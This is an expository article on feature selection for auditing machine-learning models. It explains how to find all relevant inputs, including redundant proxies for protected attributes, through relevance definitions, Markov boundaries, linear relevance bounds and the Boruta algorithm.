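# How to find every input a machine-learning model depends on, including redundant proxies

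## What it means for a model to depend on an input

A machine-learning model is a function, fitted to past records, that turns a set of inputs into a prediction. A bank might use one to estimate from an applicant's income and address whether the applicant will repay a loan. Each input is called a feature and corresponds to one column in a table of records. Most research on choosing features has looked for a small set that predicts as well as the whole table, because a model with fewer features takes less computation to train and is easier to understand. But an auditor who suspects that a model relies on race or sex needs to find every input that could carry that information, including inputs that only repeat what another one supplies.

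Suppose a lender's data contain a neighbourhood score, x1, and an exact copy of it, x2, under another name. The score correlates with membership in a protected group, because members of that group live mostly in low-scoring neighbourhoods. The lender could deploy any of three models.

| Model | Formula | Output on a real record (x1 = 7, x2 = 7) | Output after someone sets x1 to 3 and leaves x2 at 7 |
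|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 | 7 | 3 |
| B | x2 | 7 | 7 |
| C | (x1 + x2) / 2 | 7 | 5 |

On every record the lender holds, the three agree. Only an artificial record, with the two columns out of step, tells them apart.

Suppose an auditor runs a method that looks for the smallest sufficient set of features. Because x1 and x2 are each sufficient on their own, the method returns only one of them, and something as arbitrary as the order of the columns may determine which. If it returns x1, the lender can delete x1, retrain, and get a model that uses the same number from x2, which the auditor's report never mentioned.

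Variable selection aims at a minimal subset of predictive features, according to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025). *MinShap* (2026), a paper on redundant features, defines V(S) as the best predictive performance anyone can get from a set of features S, and the target as the smallest S for which V(S) equals V of all the features together. For the lender, V({x1}), V({x2}) and V({x1, x2}) are equal, so {x1} and {x2} both meet this definition. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, pointed out that the best subset need not be unique, since either of two perfectly correlated features can replace the other. One of the axioms in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* is stricter and counts a feature as important only if performance drops in its absence. By that axiom, neither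 of the lender's columns is important, because removing either one alone leaves performance unchanged.

Newer scores have kept the same property, often on purpose. *MCIR* (2026) measures what a feature adds beyond a chosen neighbourhood of other features, so an exact duplicate of a feature in that neighbourhood scores zero. The analyst's choice of neighbourhoods determines which of two copies keeps any credit. The score cannot distinguish an original from a copy without further information about how the data arose.

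### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law or a standard of fairness rules out as a ground for decisions. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that stands in for a protected attribute. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of postal code, which can stand in for ethnicity where a city's neighbourhoods divide along ethnic lines. The best-known historical case is redlining, in which firms refused services to people in neighbourhoods they considered "risky" because of the residents' race or ethnicity.

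A model can still depend on a protected attribute after its column is deleted. Weerts and colleagues note that if the outcome is associated with the attribute, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association, and that other columns often allow a model to infer the attribute. Developers may not know that a link exists, especially if it arises only when several features are combined. In the lender's table, x1 and x2 are both proxies, so a list with only one of them omits an input through which the model could disadvantage applicants because of where they live.

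### Relevant features

A feature is redundant when it repeats information about the outcome that other features already supply. The outcome here is repayment, which the lender wants to predict, not the model's output. An exact copy of another feature is the extreme case, but a noisy copy can also be redundant. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the outcome Y equals X1, and X2 is X1 plus a little random noise. X2 predicts Y well on its own but adds nothing once X1 is known.

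The formal name for that second situation is conditional independence. A feature X is conditionally independent of Y given a set of other features S if, once the values in S are known, learning X leaves the probabilities for Y where they were:

p(Y | X, S) = p(Y | S).

*MinShap* shows that, under standard assumptions about the error measure and the class of models, a set of features is sufficient exactly when the outcome is conditionally independent of the remaining features given that set. Repayment is conditionally independent of x2 given x1, and of x1 given x2, so either column is sufficient on its own.

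Adding to S can create dependence as well as remove it. The standard example is exclusive-or. Let X1 and X2 be two fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Either flip alone leaves Y at even odds, but the two together determine it. A search that tests features one at a time against the outcome would therefore discard both.

John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, combined exclusive-or with redundancy to show that the definitions of relevance then in use did not work. Their example has five features, each 0 or 1. Y is the exclusive-or of X1 and X2, as before; X4 is always the opposite of X2, and X5 is always the opposite of X3. All eight possible records are equally likely. A correct definition should classify X1 as indispensable, X2 and X4 as interchangeable so that only one is needed, and X3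 and X5 as useless. Under two of the four definitions they tested, only X1 is relevant; under another, no feature is; and under the remaining one, all five are.

Their remedy was to have two degrees of relevance.

- A feature is strongly relevant if it still carries information about the outcome when all the other features are known. In the example this is X1.
- A feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but carries information about the outcome given some subset of the others, possibly the empty one. X2 qualifies, because together with X1 it determines Y, and it falls short of strong relevance only because X4 is also in the table. The same goes for X4.

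Whatever is neither strongly nor weakly relevant is irrelevant, like X3 and X5.

If the neighbourhood score helps to predict repayment, x1 and x2 are both weakly relevant, and neither is strongly relevant because each makes the other dispensable. If the data also includes income, and income adds information about repayment that the neighbourhood does not provide, income is strongly relevant. The all-relevant set contains every strongly or weakly relevant feature, which here means income, x1 and x2. The minimal-optimal set is the smallest set that still allows the best possible prediction, which here means income with either x1 or x2. Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*, separated the problems of finding these two sets and proved that finding the all-relevant set is much harder.

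A small set of inputs can also be a poor choice. The FOCUS algorithm tries every subset of inputs and keeps the smallest one that determines the label. John and colleagues describe what happens when it is applied to medical records that include each patient's social security number. Because every patient has a different number, the number alone determines every diagnosis in the training data. FOCUS therefore keeps only that number, and the resulting model is useless for new patients.

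### Features that a model uses

The definitions so far concern only the data, so x1 has the same status under them whether the lender deployed A, B or C. Nilsson and colleagues therefore have a separate definition for a trained classifier, which works as a test. The test takes a random record and replaces only the value of the feature under study, using a fresh value drawn independently from that feature's overall distribution. If the classifier's output changes with positive probability, the classifier uses the feature.

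By this test, model A uses only x1, model B uses only x2, and model C uses both. The test doesn't use the outcome, so it doesn't require knowing who repaid.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give a version that also avoids probabilities. A function ignores a feature if another function that never receives the feature produces the same output at every possible input. They distinguish this from ignoring a feature locally, around one particular input. For example, a model that approves anyone with a score above 5 gives the same answer at 8.9, 9 and 9.1, so it ignores the score locally around 9, even though it uses the score to decide whom to approve. In this report, "uses" has the global meaning, so a model uses an input if changing that input alone changes the output in at least some cases.

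A model can ignore a relevant feature. Model B doesn't use x1, which is weakly relevant, and even the best possible classifier can ignore a strongly relevant feature. Nilsson and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to lending. Suppose the only feature is a number x between 0 and 1, and the probability of default is x/2. The feature is strongly relevant because the risk rises with x. But the risk never exceeds one half, so the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes predicts repayment for everybody, and redrawing x never changes its prediction. This contradicts the claim by John and colleagues that removing a strongly relevant feature always reduces accuracy. If the lender wants a probability of default instead of a yes or no, the best model does use x.

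The choice of error measure can have the same effect. Ewald and colleagues construct an outcome whose average depends on one feature and whose spread depends on another. A model that minimises squared error only has to predict the average, so it can be optimal while ignoring the feature that governs the spread. Limits on the form of the model matter too. Kohavi and John consider a target that is true when X3 is true or when X1 and X2 are both true. All three features are relevant, but if the model can only be a single chain of "and" conditions, the best one is X3 alone, which is right 87.5% of the time, and adding either of the others makes it worse.

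A model can also use a feature that carries no information about the outcome. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two identical columns unrelated to the outcome and a model that outputs their difference, x1 − x2. The output is zero on every real record, but redrawing x1 alone changes it. The model therefore uses x1, even though x1 is irrelevant to the outcome by any definition.

People who build models have a good reason to leave out weakly relevant features. Nilsson and colleagues simulated data with ten features in five pairs, each with one strongly relevant feature and one redundant companion. They trained a standard linear classifier on samples of 10 to 100 records, once with all ten features and once with only the five strongly relevant ones. Averaged over 20 runs, the classifiers with five features made fewer errors. The companions added nothing that an ideal classifier could use,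 and with so few records they made learning harder.

### Two common scores

In practice analysts rarely settle for a yes or no on each feature. They compute a score, and two scores come up constantly.

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when someone shuffles one feature's values among the records. The shuffled column has the same values as before, but each value now sits in the wrong row, so any link with the outcome is gone. If L measures the error of a prediction, f is the model, and X̃j is the shuffled version of feature j, then in the notation of Ewald and colleagues the score is

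E[L(Y, f(X̃j, X−j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))],

where E is an average over records and X−j stands for all the other features, which stay put. Take a model that computes exclusive-or perfectly. Its error rate is zero. Shuffle X1, and the new value matches the old one half the time, so the model is now wrong on half the records and X1 has a permutation importance of 0.5. The analyst does not have to retrain anything.

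The Shapley value is a method from game theory, proposed by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a single prediction, it starts from the model's average output, with no feature known, and reveals the record's features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected output when it is revealed. That change depends on which features were revealed earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. For the exclusive-or model and a record with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, the average output is 0.5 and the output for this record is 1. In either order, the expected output stays at 0.5 after the first feature is revealed and rises to 1 after the second. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets half of the 0.5 increase, or 0.25. The credits always add up to the difference between the record's output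 and the average.

Different importance scores often give different results for the same model. Ewald and colleagues trained a model on 731 days of bicycle rentals with 12 features and ranked the features twice, by permutation importance and by how much the error grew when they refitted the model without each feature in turn. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data made the top six on both lists, but in different positions. Raskutti and colleagues argue that such disagreements often arise because the methods use different definitions of what it means for a feature to matter, not because one method is less accurate. The lender's case is simple enough to make these definitions easy to tell apart when we ask which inputs model A depends on.

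- If dependence is a fact about the data, the answer is x1 and x2, because each carries information about repayment in the lender's records.
- If it is a fact about the trained function, the answer is x1 alone, because no change to x2 ever alters what model A puts out.
- If it belongs to all equally good models, the answer is a range for each input, from the least to the most that any well-performing model relies on it, as in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), and for x1 that range runs from no reliance in model B to complete reliance in model A.
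- If what counts is the protected information that reaches the decision, the answer is membership of the protected group, under whichever column name it arrives, provided that the neighbourhood score both reveals the group (proxy capacity) and drives the output (proxy use).

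## The view that dependence is a fact about the data

The case for finding every relevant feature comes from biology. Laboratories can measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. To learn which genes matter for a disease, researchers typically fitted a classifier to separate sick samples from healthy ones, then studied the few genes it kept. Nilsson and colleagues objected that selecting for accuracy favours genes with a strong signal and little measurement noise, which need not be the biologically important ones. For example, many transcription factors play a part in cancer, but they are often present in amounts that instruments can barely detect.

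Mnich and Rudnicki (2018), in *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search*, describe a hypothetical case. Three genes, a, b and c, each become slightly more active and together suppress a gene D, which causes the condition under study. They also switch on a gene E, whose activity changes by orders of magnitude but has no effect on the condition. E alone may be enough for a good predictive model, so a search for the smallest set of inputs can return E and leave out all three genes that drive the process. A complete list would include E as well as those three, because a gene can be relevant without being a cause. Biologists would still need experiments to find out which genes cause the condition, and they can only run those experiments on genes that are on the list.

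An auditor has a similar reason to want the complete list. The list is the same whichever model the lender deploys, and it stays complete when the lender deletes columns. An irrelevant feature carries no information about the outcome given any subset of the others, and deleting columns only reduces the number of subsets. A lender who removes x1 and retrains therefore cannot gain information about repayment from an unlisted column.

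### When the smallest set is easy to find

Nilsson and colleagues first showed that the minimal-optimal set is easy to find if the data come from a strictly positive distribution. In such a distribution, every combination of feature values within the possible range can occur, and the features almost never leave the outcome at exactly even odds. They consider this realistic for most data because measurement noise spreads the records over every combination.

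Under these conditions there is essentially only one best classifier. If it uses a certain feature, redrawing that feature alone sometimes changes the predicted class, which can only happen if the probability of the outcome changes too. The feature therefore carries information that all the others together do not, which makes it strongly relevant. So the minimal-optimal set contains only strongly relevant features. Kohavi and John had concluded from their examples that the best classifier also needs some weakly relevant features, but this can happen only when the distribution is not strictly positive.

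A related set has its own name. A Markov boundary of Y is a set of features M that makes all the remaining features uninformative,

p(Y | X) = p(Y | M),

and that stops doing so if it loses any member. A strictly positive distribution has exactly one Markov boundary, and Nilsson and colleagues proved that it consists of all the strongly relevant features. The minimal-optimal set can be smaller, because it only has to get the predicted class right, while the Markov boundary has to get the probability right. In the earlier example where the risk of default is x/2, the Markov boundary is {x} and the minimal-optimal set is empty.

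The simulated data with five pairs of features, mentioned above, make this concrete. The outcome y is −1 or +1. X1 equals y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2/3, and X2 equals X1 plus a further dose of the same noise. The other four pairs follow the same pattern. X2 correlates with the outcome, and a plot of the pair suggests that both features matter. But the probability of the outcome given the pair works out as

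p(y | x1, x2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−9·x1·y / 2)),

and x2 does not appear in it. The five odd-numbered features are strongly relevant and the five even-numbered ones weakly relevant. The best classifier predicts the sign of x1 + x3 + x5 + x7 + x9.

Nilsson and colleagues propose finding such a set with a simple form of backward elimination. The procedure trains a classifier on all the features and estimates its error. It then leaves out each feature in turn, retrains, and keeps the feature if its absence raises the error by more than a small margin ε. This takes one retraining per feature. The probability that the procedure finds the minimal-optimal set approaches 1 as the data grow, provided that the classifier and the error estimate also converge. In the ten-feature example, the share of strongly relevant features it selected, averaged over 50 runs, rose towards 1 as the number of records increased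 from 20 to 200.

Forward selection, which starts with no features and adds them one at a time, has no such guarantee. With exclusive-or, neither coin flip reduces the error on its own, so forward selection adds neither.

### Why the complete list is harder to find

Checking whether a feature is strongly relevant takes one test, given all the other features. Weak relevance can appear given any subset of the others, and a table with n features has 2^(n−1) such subsets for each feature. With 30 features, that is more than 500 million subsets per feature.

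Nilsson and colleagues proved that no general method can avoid this search, even for strictly positive distributions. Their proof uses a noisy exclusive-or, which can be illustrated with five features. Y is 1 if three coin flips give an odd number of heads. X1, X2 and X3 record the three flips, each with a little Gaussian noise. X4 is X3 plus more noise, and X5 is X4 plus still more noise. Is X5 relevant?

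- Given X1 and X2, it is. X5 is a rough reading of the third flip, and the third flip settles whether the number of heads is odd.
- If X1 or X2 is missing, the outcome stays at even odds whatever X5 shows, because one unknown flip is enough to make the total unpredictable.
- If X3 or X4 is added, X5 contributes nothing, because both are cleaner readings of the same flip.

The other four features have 16 subsets, and {X1, X2} is the only one that reveals X5. The proof constructs a distribution of this kind for any feature and any subset. A search that skips any subset will therefore miss a relevant feature in some data set.

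This result concerns the worst case, and there are two ways to avoid it. One is to limit the size of the subsets. Mnich and Rudnicki call a feature k-weakly relevant if it is informative in some group of k features that includes it. Testing features one at a time (k = 1) misses exclusive-or, but testing all pairs (k = 2) detects it. The number of groups rises quickly with k, reaching about 166 million groups of three for a table with 1,000 features, and larger groups also need more records to estimate the probabilities reliably. The other way is to assume more about the data.

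### Two faster algorithms

Nilsson and colleagues took the second approach and proposed two algorithms. The first, recursive independence testing, checks pairs of variables for dependence. It tests every feature against the outcome, then the remaining features against each one it has found, and continues until it finds no more.

Suppose the outcome is a disease and the table has four columns: a gene's activity, the laboratory's temperature, the reading of a thermometer in the corridor, and the patient's file number. The gene's activity rises with both the disease and the laboratory's temperature.

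1. Tested against the disease, only the gene shows a dependence.
2. Tested against the gene, both temperatures do.
3. Tested against the temperatures, the file number does not, so the algorithm stops and returns the gene and the two temperatures.

The laboratory's temperature alone provides no information about the disease, but it belongs on the list because high gene activity is weaker evidence of disease on a hot day. The corridor thermometer is weakly relevant because the laboratory's temperature provides the same information more accurately. The number of tests is at most the number of features in the table times the number of relevant features.

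The guarantee for this algorithm requires a strictly positive distribution with two further properties. One is composition, which means that if Y is independent of A and independent of B, it is also independent of A and B together. Composition ensures that the algorithm misses no relevant variable. This property fails when Y is the exclusive-or of two coin flips. Each flip alone is independent of Y, so the first round finds nothing and the algorithm returns an empty list, although both flips are relevant.

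Weak transitivity means that if two variables are independent both with and without knowledge of a third, the third must be independent of at least one of them. It ensures that everything the algorithm returns is relevant. It fails if, for example, a lender's loan code has two digits, one for the loan's purpose, which affects repayment, and one for the branch, which does not. A column with the branch's opening hours depends on the code, and the code depends on repayment, so the algorithm adds the opening hours to its list even though they carry no information about repayment under any circumstances.

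Jointly Gaussian variables have both properties. The properties also survive when some variables go unmeasured, which matters for gene data and for most audits.

The second algorithm, recursive Markov boundary, finds the Markov boundary of the outcome, deletes one of its members from the table, finds the boundary of what remains, and repeats this for every member and every new boundary. A redundant feature surfaces once the feature that made it redundant is gone. In the ten-feature example the first boundary contains the five odd-numbered features. Deleting X1 makes X2 strongly relevant, so X2 enters the next boundary, and the other companions appear in the same way. (Recursive independence testing finds all ten in its first round, because each of them correlates with the outcome.)

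This algorithm has a guarantee under the same assumptions, provided it can also reliably estimate Markov boundaries. In principle it can handle exclusive-or, because both flips are strongly relevant and testing each feature given all the others would find them. But Nilsson and colleagues note that such tests have very little statistical power when the table is wide, and the practical estimators they recommend instead assume composition.

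### Exact copies and multiple Markov boundaries

None of these guarantees covers the lender's table. Because x1 and x2 are equal on every record, a combination such as x1 = 7 and x2 = 3 has probability zero, so the distribution is not strictly positive. Both {income, x1} and {income, x2} are Markov boundaries. The backward elimination described above would discard both columns, because leaving out either one alone does not raise the error.

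Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021), in *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions*, point out that if every feature in a solution has a copy in the table, no feature is strongly relevant. They therefore divide weakly relevant features into two kinds. A replaceable feature, like x1 or x2, belongs to some of the smallest sufficient sets but not others. A redundant feature, like X2 in the ten-feature example, belongs to none.

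A dataset can have several Markov boundaries even when no column is a copy of another. Suppose repayment depends only on which side of a railway line an applicant lives, and the table lists both the district and the nearest school. Neither column determines the other, but each determines the side of the line, so either is enough. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, constructed a gene network with this property, in which two genes are interchangeable but only one is a cause of the disease. An algorithm that returns a single boundary may return the wrong one, and a larger sample does not help. Wang and Wang (2017) proved that when there are several Markov boundaries, no measure of causal effect that can be identified from the data satisfies a set of natural criteria.

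Small samples add to the problem, because they make sets that differ slightly in accuracy look equally good. Statnikov and Aliferis tried to separate the two causes using simulated data that closely imitated real gene measurements. As the sample grew, the number of equally predictive sets fell at first, but with 4,500 or more records it stayed between 160 and 644, so the remaining multiplicity seems to be a property of the data.

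They propose listing every Markov boundary instead of every relevant feature. *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) develops this approach into a family of algorithms called TIE*. The method runs an ordinary algorithm to find one boundary, removes some features from the table, and runs the algorithm again. If the new set predicts as well as the first, it is another boundary. The method repeats this until there are no removals left to try. On the lender's table, the first run might return {income, x1}. Removing x1 gives {income, x2}, which predicts equally well, so the method adds it to the list. Removing income gives a set that predicts worse, so the method rejects it.

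In tests by Statnikov and Aliferis on simulated data with 72 boundaries, TIE* found all 72, whether the table had 30 variables or 1,000. A simpler method, which deletes every variable it has already selected before searching again, found only one, because all 72 boundaries had a variable in common. On six pairs of real gene data sets, each method selected variables in one data set and was tested on the other. The sets that TIE* selected reached the highest accuracy in five of the six pairs, and none of the eight rival methods did so in more than two.

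A list of boundaries shows an auditor which features can replace which, but it can become very long. If ten features each have one copy, there are 2^10 = 1,024 boundaries but only 20 relevant features. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos developed an alternative to TIE* that finds similar solutions and is often orders of magnitude faster, but they still recommend capping the number of sets to examine.

More seriously, even a complete list of Markov boundaries can omit relevant features. The ten-feature example has only one Markov boundary, so TIE* would return the five odd-numbered features but not their noisy companions. If those five were proxies for a protected attribute and the lender deleted them, the companions would still carry much of the same information.

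The answer also depends on how a solution is defined. Mnich and Rudnicki give an example in which X1 equals the outcome, X2 is pure noise and X3 is X1 + X2. A lender who deletes X1 can recover it exactly by subtracting X2 from X3. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos count only sets of the smallest possible size, so {X1} is the only solution. The definition of a Markov boundary requires only that no member be superfluous, so {X2, X3} also qualifies. All three features, including the noise, are weakly relevant.

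### Relevance bounds for linear models

Göpfert, Pfannschmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretation of Linear Classifiers by Means of Feature Relevance Bounds*, made the problem manageable by considering only linear classifiers. Their method calculates how much weight each feature can receive in any linear classifier that performs about as well as a good one. This is partly in line with the view that dependence is a fact about all equally good models, but the purpose is still to find all the relevant features and separate the strongly relevant from the weakly relevant.

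A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, subtracts an offset b, and predicts a class from the sign. The method first trains a baseline classifier and records two numbers: μ, the sum of the absolute weights, and ρ, the total amount by which records fall short of a safe distance from the dividing line. For each feature j it then finds the smallest and largest possible values of |wj| among all linear classifiers that satisfy

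|w1| + … + |wd| ≤ (1 + δ)·μ and total shortfall ≤ ρ,

where δ is a small tolerance. The limit on the weights is there because, together with the limit on the shortfall, it bounds the error to expect on new records. If the smallest value is above zero, every near-optimal linear classifier needs the feature, and the method counts it as strongly relevant. If the smallest value is zero and the largest is not, it is weakly relevant. If both are zero, it is irrelevant.

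If a table has the columns X1, X2 and an exact copy of X2, and the best score is X1 + X2, then the weights (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0.5, 0.5) all give the same predictions and have the same sum. With no tolerance, the range is therefore 1 to 1 for X1, and 0 to 1 for both X2 and its copy. The method flags both X2 and its copy, and shows that either is enough without the other. It solves only three linear programs per feature, a standard type of optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time.

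Göpfert and colleagues tested the relevance bounds on simulated data in which they knew the relevant features. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of relevant features found with the share of selected features that are relevant. A perfect score is 1. With 3 relevant and 11 irrelevant features, the relevance bounds scored 1.00 and Boruta, a method that compares real features with shuffled ones, scored 0.89. With 12 relevant and 6 irrelevant features, the relevance bounds scored 0.98 and Boruta scored 0.96.

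They also applied it to a breast cancer data set with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. All 30 were only weakly relevant. As a check, they trained a classifier on each set of 29 features, and none did worse than the classifier with all 30. This makes sense because the columns contain the mean, standard error and worst value of ten properties, some of which, such as radius, perimeter and area, are closely related. When they kept only the ten standard errors, the one for area became strongly relevant. Nilsson and colleagues had run their backward elimination on the same data with ε set to zero, and it kept 7 of the 30 features. An auditor with that list would not have known that other columns could replace each of the seven.

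Because the method uses only linear models, it works less well when the boundary between the classes is non-linear. Pfannschmidt and Hammer (2020), in *Sequential Feature Classification in the Context of Redundancies*, tested a later version of the relevance bounds on simulated data. On eight data sets with a linear boundary, it identified the relevant features perfectly, with an F1 of 1.00 on each. On four with a non-linear boundary, it found 80% of the relevant features and selected no irrelevant ones, but it recognised only 16% of the strongly relevant features as such and labelled many of the others weakly relevant. On these four data sets, the linear models classified only about 71% of the training records correctly, so the ranges described models far from the best available. The method was also slow, taking 201 seconds on a table with 2,000 records and 70 features.

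Pfannschmidt and Hammer's alternative uses random forests, which combine many decision trees and can represent non-linear relationships. It takes the full set of relevant features from Boruta and tests each for strong relevance by leaving it out and refitting. On the non-linear data, it identified 82% of the strongly relevant features but only 51% of the weakly relevant ones, which include the redundant proxies.

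## Boruta and other tests against shuffled copies

Pfannschmidt and Hammer took their list of relevant features from Boruta. Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak (2017) compared several all-relevant methods in *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*. They found that Boruta was the most cited, with 103 citations by July 2017, while the second most cited method had 40.

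Boruta addresses a weakness of methods that judge features by removing them and measuring the change in accuracy. Kursa and Rudnicki (2010), in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, argue that a loss of accuracy shows the removed feature is important, but that a feature can be important even if removing it causes no loss, because another feature may compensate, as x2 would for x1. Testing each feature separately against the outcome can also miss relevant features, because it doesn't detect exclusive-or patterns. An all-relevant method therefore needs a score that a redundant feature can receive while its copy is still in the table, and a way to distinguish a low but real score from one produced by chance.

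### How the algorithm works

Boruta takes its scores from a random forest. Each tree in the forest learns from a random sample of the records and divides them step by step, using one feature at each split. That feature must come from a small random selection, so a redundant feature can be used when the feature it duplicates is left out. Suppose the lender's table has ten features. Boruta adds ten shuffled columns, for a total of 20, and the default selection size is about the square root of that total, so four. In roughly one split in six, the selection includes x2 but not x1. The forest therefore contains many trees that rely on x2, even though x1 supplies the same information.

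The score is a form of permutation importance. It is computed separately for each tree that uses the feature, on records left out of that tree's training. The feature's Z score is the average loss of accuracy divided by its standard deviation across the trees. Kursa and Rudnicki warn that these Z scores don't follow the standard normal distribution, so the usual tables can't be used to judge which ones are significant. Boruta instead compares each feature's Z score with those of features that are useless by construction.

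1. Copy every feature and shuffle each copy's values among the records. These copies are the shadow features. A shadow has exactly the same values as its original, but any link with the outcome is accidental. (If the table has fewer than five features, Boruta still adds at least five shadows.)
2. Train a random forest on the real and shadow features together, and compute all the Z scores.
3. Find the highest Z score among the shadows, and give a hit to every real feature that beats it.
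4. For each undecided feature, test whether its hits so far are significantly more or fewer than half the number of rounds.
5. Confirm the features with significantly more. Reject those with significantly fewer, and remove them and their shadows for good.
6. Shuffle new shadows and repeat, until every feature has a decision or the run reaches its limit, normally 100 rounds. Any feature still undecided is tentative.

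The test in step 4 treats each round as the toss of a fair coin. In his doctoral thesis, Kursa (2016), in *Robust and efficient approach to feature selection with machine learning*, states the null hypothesis as a hit in half of the rounds. The probability of getting at least h hits in n rounds is then

P(H ≥ h) = [C(n, h) + C(n, h+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2^n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of n. The default significance level is 0.01, and current versions divide it by the number of features to allow for testing many at once. With ten features, the probability must fall below 0.001.

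In an example with invented numbers, x2 scores 5.1 in round 1 and the best shadow scores 2.4, so x2 gets a hit. In round 4, many trees happen to use x1 instead, and x2 gets no hit because it scores only 1.9 and a shadow scores 2.2. x2 gets a hit in all the other rounds.

| Rounds so far | Hits for x2 | Probability of at least that many hits from coin tosses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.19 | undecided |
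| 10 | 9 | 0.011 | undecided |
| 13 | 12 | 0.0017 | undecided |
| 14 | 13 | 0.0009 | confirmed |

Boruta rejects a column of application numbers after round 10 if it has had no hits, because ten misses in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024. A feature still undecided at round 100 with 35 to 65 hits stays tentative.

Kursa and Rudnicki use ozone measurements with 12 features to show why one forest is not enough. After 48 forests, Boruta had confirmed nine features and rejected three. In one of those forests, a shadow scored higher than two of the confirmed features did in any forest. When they stopped the run early, two features were still tentative. The full run confirmed one of them, which had hits in 44 of the 48 forests, and rejected the other, which had hits in 6.

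Boruta's fair-coin standard is hard for a useless feature to meet. Sinha, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Features Beat Noise* that a useless feature beats the best of l noise features with probability 1/(l + 1), or 1 in 11 against ten shadows, if its scores behave like those of the noise features. But Boruta uses the same records in every round, so a column that happens to correlate with repayment in those records can beat the shadows repeatedly, and extra rounds only add to its hits. The best shadow also becomes easier to beat as the run goes on, because Boruta removes each rejected feature's shadow along with the feature.

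### Results on data with known answers

The organisers of a 2003 feature-selection contest built Madelon, an artificial data set, to be difficult. It has 2,000 records and 500 features. The records cluster around the 32 corners of a five-dimensional cube, and each corner is randomly assigned to one of two classes. Five features give a record's position in the cube, with some noise, and 15 more are random linear combinations of those five. The other 480 are pure noise. Kursa and Rudnicki ran Boruta on Madelon once. After 51 forests and just under two hours, it had confirmed all 20 relevant features and rejected the other 480.

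This is a good test of redundancy because, as Kursa and Rudnicki (2011) note in a later paper, *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest*, all 20 relevant features are only weakly relevant, since the others can make up for the loss of any one. They also cite an earlier forest-based method that selected 130 features as relevant on the same data. However, 2,000 records is plenty for a signal this strong. A plain ranking from a single forest closely matched Boruta's selection when it kept the same number of features, so Boruta mainly helped by determining how many to keep.

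The 2011 paper covers harder cases. It tested Boruta on tables of 30 different sizes, from 125 to 2,000 records and from 125 to 4,000 features, each with ten relevant features built around an exclusive-or pattern. Boruta found all ten in every repetition for 20 of the 30 sizes. It had more trouble with few records and many features, where the two features that generated the outcome could score lower than noise. Kursa and Rudnicki also added noise columns to four real data sets. In three of them, the number of noise columns that Boruta confirmed as relevant rose slowly, from about two in a table of 125 features to about six in a table of 2,000. In one of those three, on German credit applicants, Boruta also found fewer of the original features as the number of noise columns grew.

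Degenhardt and colleagues, who did not help develop Boruta, simulated tables with 5,000 features and 100 individuals. The outcome depended on three hidden variables, each represented in the table by a group of correlated features, so the relevant features were heavily redundant.

| Measure | Boruta | Vita | Recursive feature elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant features found, groups of 50 | 79% | 62% | 7% |
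| Overlap between selections from two real data sets on sex | about 85% | about 85% | 0% |

Vita, another all-relevant method, estimates the scores of useless features from the zero and negative scores in the table. Recursive feature elimination looks for a small set that predicts well, so an auditor who used it could miss other relevant inputs. In the real data, which recorded chemical marks at 21,761 positions on the DNA of newborns, it chose only two positions from each of the two data sets, with none in common.

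With groups of ten instead of 50, the methods each found about 60% of the relevant features. Most of the misses were in the group with the weakest effect on the outcome, where some features were found in fewer than one repetition in ten. When nothing in the table was related to the outcome, Boruta still confirmed four or five of the 5,000 features on average, while Vita typically confirmed none. Degenhardt and colleagues recommend both methods for wide tables, but Vita needs a large number of useless features to work. A lender's table usually has many records and few columns, so only Boruta suits it.

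Stability was lower on cancer gene data. Kursa (2014), in *Robustness of Random Forest-based gene selection methods*, ran four methods on 30 random resamples of each of four data sets, which had between 38 and 102 patients. He counted a gene as consistent if a method selected it in more resamples than chance would explain. About 55% of the genes in a typical Boruta selection were consistent. RF-ACE, the other all-relevant method, selected at least 62% of all genes in every data set, and at most about 20% of its selections were consistent. Kursa is one of Boruta's two developers, so this comparison carries less weight than the one by Degenhardt and colleagues, but one of its findings does not favour Boruta in particular. Forests trained on the four methods' selections had nearly the same error rates, although the selections ranged from a handful of genes to thousands, so good accuracy on the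 selected features is no evidence that the list is complete.

### Variants with other scores

The comparison with shadows works with any score that ranks features, and the Boruta software lets users supply their own. Kursa's thesis explains that the result is all-relevant only if the score comes from a model that examines all the features fairly, without regularisation (a penalty for using additional features). Such a penalty favours using x1 alone over using x1 and x2 together, so the test can miss copies.

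XGBoost, a popular program for building decision trees, causes a similar problem. It adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, so once the trees have used x1, little error remains for x2 to correct. In Boruta's manual, *Wrapper Algorithm for All Relevant Feature Selection*, Kursa and Rudnicki (2025) warn that XGBoost scores in practice turn Boruta into a minimal-optimal method, and they strongly advise against using them. An auditor who picks XGBoost to match the lender's own software would lose Boruta's ability to find redundant inputs.

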